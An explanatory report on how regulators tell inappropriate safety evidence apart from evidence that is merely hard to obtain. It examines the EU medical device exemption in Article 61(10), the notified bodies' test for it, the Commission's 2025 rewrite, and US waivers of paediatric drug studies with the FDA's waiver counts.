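# Exemptions from safety evidence: how regulators separate evidence that is inappropriate from evidence that is hard to get

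## What an exemption from an evidence requirement is, and why firms stretch it

Safety regulators seldom test products themselves. They require firms to run trials of a medicine, toxicity studies of a chemical, or structured tests of what an AI model can do. An evidence requirement is a rule that a firm must produce specified tests, studies or data before or after it sells or uses something. No list of tests fits every product, so these rules usually come with an exemption, which lets a firm omit some of the required evidence. Firms have reason to interpret exemptions broadly, because each test they omit saves money and removes a chance of an unwelcome result.

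EU law normally requires clinical data on a medical device, meaning data from its use in people, but Article 61(10) of the device regulation exempts some lower-risk devices when such data are "not deemed appropriate". Kearney and Partridge (2026) wrote *Article 61.10 Clinical Evaluation based on non-clinical data* for BSI, a notified body, which is a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess medical devices and that the manufacturer pays. Their illustrative case is a surgical instrument for injecting bone cement into a fractured vertebra. Its manufacturer claims the exemption, arguing that bench tests show whether the instrument bends, breaks or delivers cement, and that published research covers the procedure as a whole but doesn't assess the instrument.

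The maker may be making that argument because patients' results would add nothing to the bench tests, or because they would add a good deal and it has not collected them. Kearney and Partridge refuse the exemption because the instrument can affect how much cement leaks and how often bones fracture afterwards, and makers of similar instruments had used data from the procedure. This maker was also planning a survey and a study of its own once the instrument was on sale, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such data are not appropriate.

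### Three grounds for omitting evidence

An exemption for inappropriateness applies when the evidence would not inform the safety decision even if the firm obtained it. Kearney and Partridge give the example of a refrigerator for tissue samples. It needs to hold a steady and accurate temperature, which can be checked with a thermometer, and there would be nothing to measure in a trial with patients.

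Impossibility, as a ground for exemption, means that no one could obtain the evidence, however hard they tried. The law professor Wendy Wagner discusses an example in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Toxicologists who suspect that a chemical causes cancer cannot ethically test it by feeding it to people, whatever a firm's budget, so they extrapolate from animals and accept the remaining uncertainty.

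Evidence is hard to get when it would be informative and the firm could obtain it, but only by spending money, time or effort. Another of Kearney and Partridge's cases concerns a sterile salt solution for washing wounds. Its maker concedes that a clinical study would raise no ethical problem, but argues that studying such a familiar product would waste health-care resources and patients' time. The reviewers accept that a formal trial may be impractical, but they point to outcomes worth knowing, such as infection rates and wound healing, and to cheaper sources of data that the maker had not considered.

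Most claims for an exemption can be sorted with two questions. The first is whether a reviewer would use the missing data if they were available. The refrigerator's reviewer would not, but the reviewers of the chemical and the salt solution would. The second is whether more money and time could produce the data. They could for the salt solution, but not for the chemical, which would require a cancer experiment on humans.

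The line between impossibility and difficulty is less firm than this suggests. According to a calculation Wagner cites, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would require feeding and caring for three million dosed animals and three million undosed ones for up to two years. She counts this among the things science cannot find out, though the obstacle is expense. A study can be so expensive that it is impossible in practice, and a rule that grants exemptions only for impossibility needs someone to decide how expensive that is.

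Difficulty can be a legitimate reason for an exemption, because a study can cost far more than its answer is worth. But a firm that gives this reason should have to state both the cost and the value of the answer, a comparison it avoids if it claims instead that the evidence is inappropriate.

### Why rules need exemptions

Required tests can stop being useful. Vaccine makers long had to inject samples of their product into small animals and watch for illness, in what was called the abnormal toxicity or innocuity test. In 2018 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended omitting the test, judging that this would not compromise quality or safety. EDQM (2018), the Council of Europe's directorate for the quality of medicines, welcomed the decision.

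The rabbit pyrogen test, by contrast, did detect contamination that causes fever. Laboratory methods can now detect it too, and the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets official quality standards for medicines, has dropped the test. The Council of Europe's *Rabbit reprieve* (2024) cites a reported 400,000 rabbits used in the test each year worldwide. This example supports requiring substitute evidence, which a firm must supply in place of the evidence it omits.

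In medicine the burden also falls on people. A biosimilar is a close copy of a biological drug, and its maker has often had to run a trial comparing their effects in patients. The US drug regulator, the FDA, says such a trial can take one to three years and cost $24 million. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) puts typical enrolment at 400 to 600 people. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to cut back clinical testing it considers unnecessary for biosimilars and to rely more on laboratory comparison of the proteins and on measurements of how the body handles them. If these are enough to show whether the copy works like the original, several hundred people join an unnecessary trial, and other patients wait longer for a cheaper drug.

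Even here, the agency mixes the grounds by mentioning the cost of the trials alongside its judgment that they are unnecessary. A trial's cost, whether $24 million or much less, doesn't determine how informative it is. The scientific case for an exemption has to rest on what the laboratory comparison can show.

### How difficulty passes for something else

Part of the trouble is that the EU device regulation does not define "appropriate", as Kearney and Partridge note. Their list of acceptable reasons includes the refrigerator, a clear case of inappropriateness, but also trials that would be unethical, which comes closer to impossibility. The maker of the salt solution used the same word for its argument about resources. The word has an even broader meaning in American law. In *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case about emissions from power plants, the US Supreme Court called "appropriate" a "classic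 broad and all-encompassing term" and held that the environmental regulator could not treat cost as irrelevant to it. The ruling has no force in Europe, but it gives some support to lawyers who read "appropriate" as including cost.

A requirement to do what is "practicable" openly takes cost into account. British employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive's guide for its own staff, takes the phrase's meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 judgment. The phrase is narrower than "physically possible", because the employer weighs the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may stop reducing the risk only where the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. In the guide's deliberately crude examples, £1 million is too much to spend to spare five people bruised knees,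 but plainly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

"Feasible" looks stricter, but courts and regulators have read cost and inconvenience into it as well. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust in mills, the majority read the word as "capable of being done" and held that the workplace safety agency, OSHA, did not have to weigh costs against benefits. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how lower courts divided the word into technological and economic feasibility, and how OSHA came to presume a limit economically feasible if it costs an industry less than 1% of revenues and less than 10% of profits. When OSHA set its limit for cadmium in 1992, it decided against a lower one partly because many more employees would have had to wear respirators full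 time, and it acknowledged that respirators reduce comfort, communication and productivity. Workers were capable of wearing respirators, and the same rule required some of them to. These rulings concern protective measures, but drafters of evidence requirements use the same vocabulary.

The reviewer also knows less than the firm. OSHA uses site visits and surveys to learn what an industry can manage, and *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* argues that neither can give the agency full information in a reasonable time, so it struggles to demand more than common industry practice. Someone reviewing a claimed exemption has a similar problem, because the firm knows what the study would cost, how long it would take and what its engineers privately expect it to find. If the firm says the study is too difficult, the reviewer can ask for the budget. Claiming that the study is inappropriate doesn't depend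 on a budget, which gives the firm one more reason to prefer that claim.

Evidence may also be missing because a firm never did the research. Wagner's 1997 article distinguishes what science cannot find out from what it could find out if someone paid for the research, and accuses American courts of confusing the two. People who sue over a toxic product must show that it caused their illness. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore generally avoid liability, while one that looks for long-term harm may produce evidence that can be used against it. Wagner concludes that it is rational for manufacturers to remain ignorant, and reports that over 80% of the chemicals then in commerce had no available toxicity research.

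That figure fits her argument but doesn't prove it, since a firm may skip a test nobody requires to save the fee rather than to avoid lawsuits. The incentive is still real, and Wagner (2022) returned to it in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposing that liability rules force companies to investigate what they have chosen not to know. An exemption can protect a regulated firm in the same way. A firm that wins one on a false ground avoids both the cost of the test and the consequences of a bad result, and an inspector who later opens the file finds an argument instead of data.

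It is hard to say how often firms do this deliberately, because a manufacturer that misunderstands the rule can submit the same argument as one that is exploiting it. Kearney and Partridge report that makers of older, lower-risk devices without enough clinical evidence increasingly invoke the European exception, but give no count. *Clinical Evaluation Based on Non-Clinical Data* (2026), a paper from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, rules out "not available" and "difficult to generate" as arguments, presumably because manufacturers keep making them. Some of the disagreement is honest. Taylor (2025), in *Notified bodies propose steps to end 'lengthy debates' over MDR evidence rules*, reports the same association's complaint that the regulation itself demands clinical data for devices where such data may make no sense.

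### The features of an exemption clause

Six features determine how much a firm can gain by stretching its ground.

- The ground allowed. A clause can admit inappropriateness alone, add impossibility, or accept difficulty above some threshold. One loose word can admit all three.
- Who decides, and when. Under prior approval, a reviewer must accept the exemption before the firm may rely on it. Under an after-the-fact check, the firm relies on its own claim at once, and a regulator may examine it later. Prior approval takes up reviewers' time and delays honest firms along with the rest. With a later check the product may be in wide use before anyone reads the claim, and possibly nobody ever does.
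- Who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the facts stay unclear. *Edwards* put it on the employer, who must show gross disproportion. American law puts it on OSHA, which must support the feasibility of its limits with substantial evidence. Where the firm holds the relevant facts, a burden on the firm gives it a reason to produce them.
- What substitute evidence the firm owes. The maker of a steriliser may omit patient data but still has to show how far its machine reduces the number of microbes.
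- What the firm or the regulator publishes. If the reasons stay in a confidential file, nobody outside can notice that a competitor ran the test that this firm described as meaningless.
- When the exemption ends. It may last for the life of the product, lapse on a date, or fall away when a better test appears. A deferral is a permission to supply the evidence later. The duty stays in place, so a deferral suits evidence that is merely slow to arrive, provided that someone enforces the date.

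Some rules also set an adverse default, under which the regulator treats missing evidence as if the result had been unfavourable. For example, a rule might require any chemical without a skin test to carry the label for skin irritants. The manufacturer could then no longer get a clean label by skipping the test, and the regulator would not need to work out why the test was missing. But the same approach would count the refrigerator's lack of patient data as a failed trial, which is absurd, so an adverse default needs an exception for evidence that really would be uninformative. Deciding when that exception applies raises the same dispute over which evidence is inappropriate.

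### The Administrative Conference's advice on waivers

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedures, advises agencies on waivers and exemptions in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), also known as Recommendation 2017-7. The recommendation covers every kind of regulatory requirement and does not treat evidence requirements separately. Each agency decides whether to follow it, according to ACUS's official notice, *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017).

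ACUS uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone from a requirement, and "exemption" when the authority is implicit. Here "exemption" covers both, along with adaptations and exceptions under other names, whatever their legal source. ACUS also considers only cases where an agency excuses a firm in advance, not those where it sees a violation and decides not to pursue it, though the two can feel much the same to the firm.

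ACUS asks agencies to set standards and procedures for granting waivers, as far as practicable, and to make them public. Agencies should treat similar parties alike unless there are extenuating circumstances, and announce how long each waiver lasts, even if it is indefinite. They should consider inviting public comment both before settling the standards and before approving a waiver. They should also explain individual decisions in writing and publish the explanations where privacy and other legal concerns allow. ACUS favours letting firms apply by showing that they will achieve the requirement's purpose by other means, which for an evidence requirement amounts to offering substitute evidence. An agency that keeps granting the same waiver should consider rewriting the rule, much as the WHO committee did with the innocuity test.

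Most of this guards against favouritism and secrecy, but it helps less against a false claim that a test would be uninformative. ACUS justifies waivers by saying that general rules are sometimes "a poor fit", and that compliance may be "impossible or impracticable". Those phrases roughly match inappropriateness, impossibility and difficulty, but ACUS does not include recording which of these grounds an agency accepted among its nine recommendations.

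## Medical devices in Europe: when clinical data are "not deemed appropriate"

Article 61 of Regulation 2017/745, the EU's medical device regulation, contains an evidence requirement in paragraph 1 and an exemption from it in paragraph 10. Under paragraph 1, a manufacturer must use clinical data to show that its device is safe and works as intended, and to support its conclusions about side effects and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The data can come from use of the device itself or of an equivalent one, and the manufacturer assesses them in a report called a clinical evaluation.

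Paragraph 10 uses the phrase "not deemed appropriate" without specifying who makes that judgment. In practice, the manufacturer decides first, and a notified body may then disagree.

A manufacturer that wants the exemption must justify leaving out clinical data based on its risk analysis, how the device interacts with the body, the intended clinical performance and the claims it makes for the device. It must also explain in its technical file why non-clinical testing alone is adequate, so a good argument against patient data won't succeed if the bench tests are weak. Neither requirement refers to cost, delay or the practical obstacles to a study.

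The exemption is open only to non-implantable devices in the lower three of the EU's four risk classes, which run from class I (low risk, such as sticking plasters) through IIa and IIb to class III (high risk, such as heart valves). Paragraph 10 applies "without prejudice to paragraph 4", so it doesn't override that paragraph's requirement for clinical investigations (studies of the device in people) for class III devices and implants.

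Paragraphs 4 to 6 contain separate exemptions for the high-risk group. They excuse a manufacturer from running a new investigation, but the manufacturer still needs clinical data. It can rely on earlier data if it has modified its own marketed device and a notified body accepts that the two versions are equivalent, or on data from a competitor's equivalent device if a contract gives it access to the competitor's technical file. Some older devices, and familiar ones such as sutures, staples and dental fillings, need no new investigation where sufficient clinical data already exist. In all these cases the manufacturer argues that results from people's earlier use of the device, or of a similar one, are enough, whereas under paragraph 10 it argues that no such results are needed.

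### How notified bodies test a claim

Team-NB set out its reading of paragraph 10 in its paper of 21 April 2026. The paper has no legal force, but it matters because notified bodies issue the certificates needed to sell most devices above class I. Team-NB treats the paragraph as an exceptional route that changes the type of data used in a clinical evaluation but not the evaluation's aims. Its test has three steps.

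1. The manufacturer defines the device's intended purpose, including the medical condition, the patients and the users.
2. From that purpose and from current medical practice, it lists the parameters that matter: side effects and other clinical risks, the intended benefits and the outcomes that would show them, and the thresholds for an acceptable balance between benefit and risk.
3. For each parameter, it names the method of measurement that current practice treats as appropriate, and asks whether that method "materially depends on clinical data".

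The exemption is available only if validated non-clinical methods can verify every critical parameter and the conclusion about benefit and risk does not depend on clinical data. Non-clinical methods include bench tests, computer models, tests on animals and cadavers, and simulated use by clinicians. A manufacturer that can prove performance with bench tests but needs data from patients to prove safety does not qualify.

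Team-NB explicitly rejects difficulty as a justification: it does not accept "not available" or "difficult to generate" as arguments. Its position on impossibility is less clear, because "not available" could describe data that nobody has looked for or data that nobody could ethically collect. Kearney and Partridge do accept the argument that a trial would be unethical, so reviewers may not treat impossibility consistently.

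To help manufacturers argue their case, Team-NB suggests 22 questions about the device's claims, its contact with the body and its risks. Some bear directly on whether patients' results would be informative, such as whether safety depends on biological responses that laboratory methods cannot fully predict, and whether the tests represent all the tissues, diseases and users the device will encounter. Others concern how invasive the device is, how long it touches the body and how serious the worst harm could be.

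That last group measures what is at stake rather than what patients' data could reveal. A low-risk device can have effects that show up only in use. Low stakes are a sensible reason to favour an exemption, because data about a trivial risk are worth less, but this means weighing the value of the data against the difficulty of getting them. The test therefore still relies on some reasoning about difficulty, even though it rejects difficulty as an argument. Team-NB's summary of what the manufacturer must show about risk is stricter than many of its questions, because it requires showing that further clinical testing "would not provide any useful safety information".

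Relying on current practice partly makes up for the reviewer's lack of information, because a notified body can check whether competitors have published clinical results for similar devices. Team-NB warns that the exemption may be hard to justify if they have. This was one reason Kearney and Partridge refused it for the bone-cement instrument. The check works less well where a whole industry has never collected patient data, because there may be no established clinical measure for judging a new device.

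### A steriliser and a pain-relief stimulator

A steriliser for surgical instruments passes the test easily. A laboratory can measure the main parameter, the reduction in microbes, by contaminating instruments, running the machine and counting the microbes that survive.

Some clinical data involving the steriliser may still exist. Team-NB imagines a study of a new surgical technique in which the surgeons happened to use instruments sterilised in this machine. Infection rates in that study would also depend on the patients, the surgeons and the operation, so they would be weak evidence of how well the steriliser works. Team-NB concludes that these data add no "tangible value" to the case for the steriliser. The manufacturer may include them in its file and still use the exemption.

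Team-NB's example of a product that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a TENS device, which sends electric pulses through the skin. A manufacturer might say only that the device is intended to create electric pulses, which an engineer could verify with a meter. Team-NB rejects that description because people obviously use such devices to control pain. It calls pain control an implicit claim, meaning one that the manufacturer hasn't stated but that follows from how medicine uses the product. Pain relief is therefore one of the parameters to verify, and only patients can report whether their pain has eased.

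The device is the same under both descriptions. The manufacturer writes the statement of intended purpose, so if reviewers had to accept that statement, the manufacturer could win many exemptions by writing a narrow one. Team-NB's treatment of implicit claims prevents this, but it requires a reviewer who knows how clinicians and patients actually use the product.

Team-NB considers a fixed list of exempt devices not feasible for the same reason, that the need for clinical data depends on the device's purpose. Even a simple device in class IIa or IIb can have many clinical uses, with or without explicit claims, so the type of device alone does not determine whether clinical data would be informative. Manufacturers would benefit a good deal from a list because they could plan around it and would have less to argue about with their notified body. Team-NB's objection is sound for a list of device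 types but weaker for a list that pairs a device with a purpose, such as a steriliser for surgical instruments. Someone would still have to keep such a list up to date and decide how to treat products that almost match an entry.

### What manufacturers get wrong

Team-NB's list of common deficiencies includes manufacturers claiming the exemption because they have too little clinical data on their device, a reason that Team-NB's own test excludes. Others repeat the wording of paragraph 10 without explaining how it applies to their product, or ignore clinical data on similar devices. Some rely on usability data, which show whether people can operate the device, instead of data on clinically relevant outcomes.

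Another common mistake is to claim too little for the product. Makers of surgical instruments and accessories often argue that their device has no clinically relevant purpose, and some manufacturers deny that their products have any clinical benefit. But if a device has no benefit, its risks can't be justified, and it may not legally be a medical device. Team-NB reports that the same evaluations often still conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. It suggests that makers of accessories consider indirect benefits, such as making a treatment or diagnosis easier to carry out.

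Manufacturers also neglect the exemption once they have it. Paragraph 10 sets no expiry date, but Team-NB expects them to reconsider the justification when new clinical data appear or medical practice changes. In the meantime, they should normally follow the literature and gather feedback from users. Team-NB thinks a device first assessed on clinical data is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption later, unless the manufacturer has removed every explicit clinical claim and no implicit one remains.

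In Team-NB's view, a manufacturer that plans a specific clinical study after launch undermines its claim to the exemption, because the plan suggests that clinical data are appropriate after all. That inference is often fair, and Kearney and Partridge drew it about the bone-cement instrument. But because the exemption is all-or-nothing, a manufacturer that wants it has a reason not to run a study from which everyone might learn something. Team-NB softens this effect by tolerating limited data that add nothing to the case, such as complaints or the surgical study in the steriliser example, but it makes no such allowance for moderately useful data.

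Team-NB does not report how many times each deficiency occurred, how many manufacturers claim the exemption, or how many of those claims its members reject. The list is therefore good evidence of what reviewers object to, but not of how common bad claims are.

### Who reads the justification

Manufacturers choose which notified body to pay. There are 51 bodies designated under the regulation, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device rules. A body known for refusing exemptions could lose clients to one that accepts them. The regulation limits this shopping around by barring manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requiring them to disclose an earlier refusal. National authorities also designate and monitor the bodies.

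A common standard, such as the one in Team-NB's paper, should also help, because a reviewer who insists on it can point out that competitors have promised to do the same. Checking whether they do would require data on refusals, which the paper doesn't contain.

Commercial pressure can push notified bodies towards leniency, but it can also push them the other way. They earn money from assessments, so they have a financial reason to resist reforms that would reduce the number of files they read, though their warnings about safety may still be right.

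Notified bodies also do not see many of the claims before the product goes on sale. Most class I manufacturers certify their own devices, and a national authority may look at the file later. For the eligible devices in classes IIa and IIb, a notified body has to be involved before sale, but it usually reads the technical files of only a representative sample. The manufacturer of a device outside the sample may rely on its own justification for years. Article 61(10) therefore works as a rule of prior approval for the sampled devices and more like an after-the-fact check for the others.

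### The Commission's rewrite

The European Commission adopted its proposal on 16 December 2025. In the summary that accompanies the legal text, it says that the possibility of relying on non-clinical data alone "is expanded". The table compares the 2017 wording of Article 61 with the proposed amendments.

| | Regulation of 2017 | Proposal of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule (paragraph 1) | Proof that the device meets the requirements must rest on clinical data | The level of clinical evidence must be "appropriate", "taking into consideration paragraph 10" |
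| Status of the exemption (paragraph 10) | The manufacturer must justify "any such exception" | The manufacturer must give "adequate justification"; the word "exception" is gone |
| Factors to consider | Risk management, interaction with the body, intended clinical performance, the manufacturer's claims | The same, plus "the data available for the generic device group" |
| Non-clinical methods named | Performance evaluation, bench testing, pre-clinical evaluation | Adds in vitro, ex vivo and in silico testing, and computational modelling or simulation |
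| Devices that paragraph 4 keeps out | Class III devices and all implants | Class III devices and class IIb implants, unless custom-made |

Removing "exception" matters mainly because paragraph 1 would change too. Paragraph 1 currently states that the proof must rest on clinical data, so a manufacturer without such data is departing from a stated rule. The proposed version drops that statement. It requires an appropriate level of clinical evidence and refers to paragraph 10, which applies when clinical data are not deemed appropriate. "Appropriate" would remain undefined. The manufacturer would still have to justify its choice and show that its non-clinical tests are adequate, but it would be defending one of two options rather than a departure from the rule.

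The proposed paragraph lists clinical data on the generic device group, a set of devices with similar purposes or shared technology, as something to consider, but does not specify whether they count for or against an exemption. Plentiful data on the group could show that such data are informative, which would count against an exemption, or could reassure a reviewer that the new device needs no data of its own, which would count in favour.

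By contrast, the longer list of methods probably changes little. In vitro tests use cells or samples in laboratory vessels, ex vivo tests use tissue taken from a body, and in silico tests run on a computer. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* suggests naming them may be "more repackaging than reform", because the existing rules already allow laboratory tests, simulated use, computer models and animal models. Team-NB's paper supports this view because it accepts all of these methods under the present wording. The new list may still help a manufacturer whose reviewer distrusts computer models.

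Other changes in the proposal could matter more. The European Commission would let notified bodies assess the file of one representative device for a generic group, a category or a manufacturer's whole range of class IIa and IIb products. Notified bodies would no longer systematically read further sample files during surveillance, and they could audit manufacturers every two years if no safety problems had appeared. They would then be less likely to read a weak justification at any stage, whatever paragraph 10 required. The proposal would also move some products, including reusable surgical instruments, into lower risk classes. Because paragraph 4 would cover only class III devices and class IIb implants, makers of class IIa implants such as dental fillings could try to use paragraph 10 for the first time.

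Under two further changes, the authority responsible for a notified body would act as an "ombudsperson" when a manufacturer and the body disagree, and the Commission could set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees. An ombudsperson would help a manufacturer with a sound claim and an unreasonable reviewer, but could also encourage manufacturers with poor claims to keep arguing. Setting the fees would not change who pays them.

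### The case for asking less of low-risk devices

One argument for loosening the rules is that they may make devices unavailable. The European Commission considers several of the regulation's requirements disproportionate to the devices' actual risks. It warns that overly onerous requirements may lead manufacturers to stop supplying a product or delay its launch, which could harm patients. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry, and most employ fewer than 50 people. A company that small may have a useful, long-established product whose sales would never cover the cost of a clinical study.

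Manufacturers broadly share this diagnosis. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), wrote in May that the proposal "rightly addresses many structural challenges", but asked for changes to other parts. In July its *MedTech Monthly* (2026) called for more targeted regulation in proportion to risk and argued that simpler rules are compatible with patient safety.

The EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 because of the danger of shortages. The Commission attributes that danger to stricter requirements, too little capacity at notified bodies and manufacturers who were not ready. This supports a general case for reducing the burden, but it is only indirect evidence that the demand for clinical data drives low-risk devices off the market, and it does not isolate the effect of Article 61(10).

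Even a well-documented shortage would support an exemption only on the ground that clinical data are hard to get. An exemption on that ground could require a manufacturer to report its sales, the cost of the study and the likely effect of withdrawing the device. Paragraph 10 requires none of this, in its present or proposed form, so a manufacturer with a good case about cost has to present it as a scientific case about relevance.

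Other parts of the proposal deal more directly with the difficulty of getting clinical data. The Commission would replace the present lists of "well-established technology" devices with a definition, and devices that meet it would face lighter requirements. Manufacturers claiming equivalence to a competitor's device would no longer need a contract with that competitor. These changes would let manufacturers use existing knowledge without having to claim that patients' experience is irrelevant.

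Cheaper clinical data would also reduce the need for exemptions. The Commission says that its proposal would let a wider range of data qualify. Team-NB disputes this in *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), a response drawn up with about 50 notified-body experts. It fears that the new definition of clinical data would exclude retrospective studies, surveys, registries and unpublished clinical experience. It proposes a broader definition that would also cover results from a system of devices used together, such as an implant and the instruments made for it. The maker of a wound rinse might be able to afford a survey or a registry but not a trial. If the law does not count such sources as clinical data, a manufacturer has more reason to argue that it needs no clinical data at all.

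### Team-NB's proposal to delete the paragraph

In the same response, dated 7 April 2026, Team-NB welcomes the clearer list of non-clinical methods but opposes the rest of the new paragraph 10. It argues that removing "exception" could make the absence of clinical data the default for low- and medium-risk devices. That would contradict recital 63 in the regulation's preamble, which says that proof of safety should be based on clinical data. Team-NB also worries that data from a generic group of devices may not reflect the safety of the particular device. Finally, it objects that manufacturers might use the unclear phrase "not deemed appropriate" to claim the exemption where sufficient clinical data are "possible but difficult to obtain".

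This last danger already exists, since the phrase has been in the regulation from the start. Team-NB's members can now resist it by treating the paragraph as an exception, but the proposal would remove that argument and keep the ambiguity. Team-NB warns of "potentially catastrophic consequences" if medium-risk devices default to routes with little evidence, but it cites no cases of harm from the exemption. It predicts, more plausibly, that more manufacturers would choose the non-clinical route early, have their justification rejected and lose time starting again.

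Team-NB proposes removing paragraph 10 and the reference to it in the new paragraph 1. Reviewers would then assess whether the clinical and non-clinical evidence for a device, taken together, is sufficient. The Commission would have to publish guidance at the same time, stating that manufacturers should normally supply some clinical data and may rely on non-clinical data alone only where clinical data do "not inform on safety and/or performance".

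Deletion would let a manufacturer combine strong bench tests with modest patient data, and collecting more data would no longer risk losing an exemption. It would also end arguments over whether a device qualifies for the exemption.

But the remedy depends on the rest of the Commission's rewrite. If Parliament and the member states deleted paragraph 10 and kept the present paragraph 1, the law would require clinical data for the refrigerator and the steriliser. If they deleted it but adopted the new paragraph 1, the evidence required would fall on a sliding scale, and the ban on citing difficulty as a reason would move into guidance, which has less force than the regulation. A manufacturer could then argue for a very low level of evidence without stating that it was claiming an exemption. Reviewers would have more freedom to reach a sensible result, but exemptions would be harder to count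 afterwards.

The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical and research societies, insists that simplification must not weaken safety standards or reduce transparency about clinical evidence.

### Where the revision stands

The member states first discussed the proposal in general terms. Health ministers took note of a progress report on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. Agence Europe's *Medical devices, EU Member States support simplification of rules* reported that governments favoured simplification but wanted several provisions clarified, including the larger role for the European Medicines Agency.

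The Parliament's health committee published its draft report on 1 July. Oliver Schenk was the member responsible, and the deadline for amendments was 20 July, according to an agenda of the European Parliament (2026). The committee voted on 3 December. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection organisations, criticised the result the same day, warning that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's amendments "largely retain the original proposal" and add certain changes. This description is too broad to show whether the committee kept the Commission's version of paragraph 10, reworded it or removed it as Team-NB had asked.

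Health ministers then agreed on a common position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reported. The TÜV-Verband's press release *Medizinprodukte* dates the agreement to 8 December 2026. The association welcomed some progress but again objected to the reduction in independent checks. It would rather give lighter and cheaper assessments to manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety than lower the requirements for everyone. A good record might justify less frequent audits, but it would not show that clinical data on a new product were uninformative.

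The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a single text. Until a new regulation takes effect, the 2017 wording applies, and a manufacturer that leaves out clinical data must justify an "exception".

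## Medicines for children: waivers in the United States and Europe

US law on testing medicines in children is more specific about exemptions than the EU device regulation is. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (PREA) lists the grounds on which the FDA may excuse a company from studying a drug in children, and the FDA publishes how often it has accepted each ground.

The duty applies when a company seeks approval to sell a drug with a new active ingredient, or an existing drug for a new disease, in a new form, on a new dosing schedule or by a new route. FDA's *Pediatric Drug Development* (2023), a draft guide for companies, describes the assessment the company must then submit. The assessment must cover safety and effectiveness in every relevant age group from birth to 16, and support a dose for each group in which the drug is safe and effective. The company must also use a formulation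 that suits each group, which can mean developing a liquid for children who cannot swallow tablets.

Most generic copies and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the duty to run studies in children. Their makers do not need to request a waiver, so these products do not appear in the waiver statistics. FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress covering 2015 to 2020, lists ending the rare-disease exemption among three possible improvements. It reports a public health need for more information about children on the labels for over a third of the approved rare-disease uses relevant to them.

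### The American grounds for a waiver

The FDA may waive the studies for all children if the company certifies, and the agency finds, at least one of three things:

- The necessary studies are "impossible or highly impracticable", for example because there are very few patients or they live far apart.
- Evidence strongly suggests that the drug would be ineffective or unsafe in all paediatric age groups.
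- The drug offers no meaningful benefit over existing treatments for children, and few children are likely to use it.

A partial waiver covers a single age group. A company can get one on any of the same three grounds, applied to that group, or by showing that reasonable attempts to make a formulation for that group have failed.

The first ground covers both impossible studies and difficult ones, since a "highly impracticable" study is still possible with enough money and time. The FDA's examples all concern a shortage of patients rather than cost, but the wording does not limit the ground to such cases.

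Testing an unsafe drug in children would be unethical because it would expose them to harm, and the trial might only confirm what the FDA already knows. To get a waiver on the third ground, a company must prove both that few children will take its drug and that the drug is no better than existing ones. A trial of such a drug could still be informative, but few people would benefit from the information.

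### Who decides, and how a deferral differs

Waivers require prior approval. A company sets out its intentions in a paediatric study plan, due within 60 days of its meeting with the FDA after mid-stage trials. The FDA usually comments on a proposed waiver at that point and makes its decision when it approves the drug. An internal Pediatric Review Committee, whose members include paediatricians, statisticians and ethicists, reviews each request, but its recommendations do not bind the FDA division that handles the drug.

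A deferral lets the company submit the children's studies after the drug goes on sale for adults. The FDA can grant one if the drug is ready for adults before the children's studies are complete, if the agency wants more safety data before children take part, or for another "appropriate reason", such as an unfinished formulation. The company must provide a study plan, a timetable and evidence that it will do the studies as early as possible, and then report its progress every year.

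If the company misses the deadline, the FDA sends it a letter and publishes the letter and the company's reply. The agency can also declare the drug misbranded, which can lead to an injunction or seizure, but it cannot withdraw approval for a missed deadline. A regulator would be reluctant to seize a drug that adults rely on, so the published letter may be the more realistic sanction.

Deferrals can leave doctors waiting a long time for information about a drug's use in children. According to the FDA's report to Congress, about six years pass between a drug's first approval and the addition of this information to its label.

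### What the waiver counts show

FDA's *CDER Pediatric Waivers* gives cumulative figures to the end of 2024 for the agency's drug centre. FDA's *CBER Pediatric Waivers* (2022) gives cumulative figures to the end of 2022 for its much smaller biologics centre, which handles products such as vaccines.

| | Drug centre, to end of 2024 | Biologics centre, to end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers requested | 2,443 | 96 |
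| Waivers granted | 2,060 | 103 |
| *Grounds accepted:* | | |
| Studies impossible or highly impracticable | 1,669 | 54 |
| Drug probably ineffective | 21 | 5 |
| Drug probably unsafe | 119 | 4 |
| Drug probably ineffective and unsafe | 44 | 2 |
| No meaningful benefit, and few children likely to use it | 194 | 38 |
| Attempts at a children's formulation failed | 8 | 0 |

The drug centre has granted 2,060 waivers and received 2,443 requests, but the resulting 84% is not a success rate, because the requests include some in applications that the FDA has not yet approved, as well as some that it has refused. The problem is clearer in the biologics centre's figures, which show more waivers granted than companies requested. That centre counts requests from applications and grants from approval letters, and the FDA can also waive studies on its own initiative.

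The FDA can grant one waiver on several grounds, so the drug centre warns in its notes that the grounds will total more than the number of waivers. But they total 2,055, five fewer than the 2,060 waivers granted, so at least five waivers must be missing from the breakdown. The error is small, but it means the table isn't an exact record of the FDA's reasoning.

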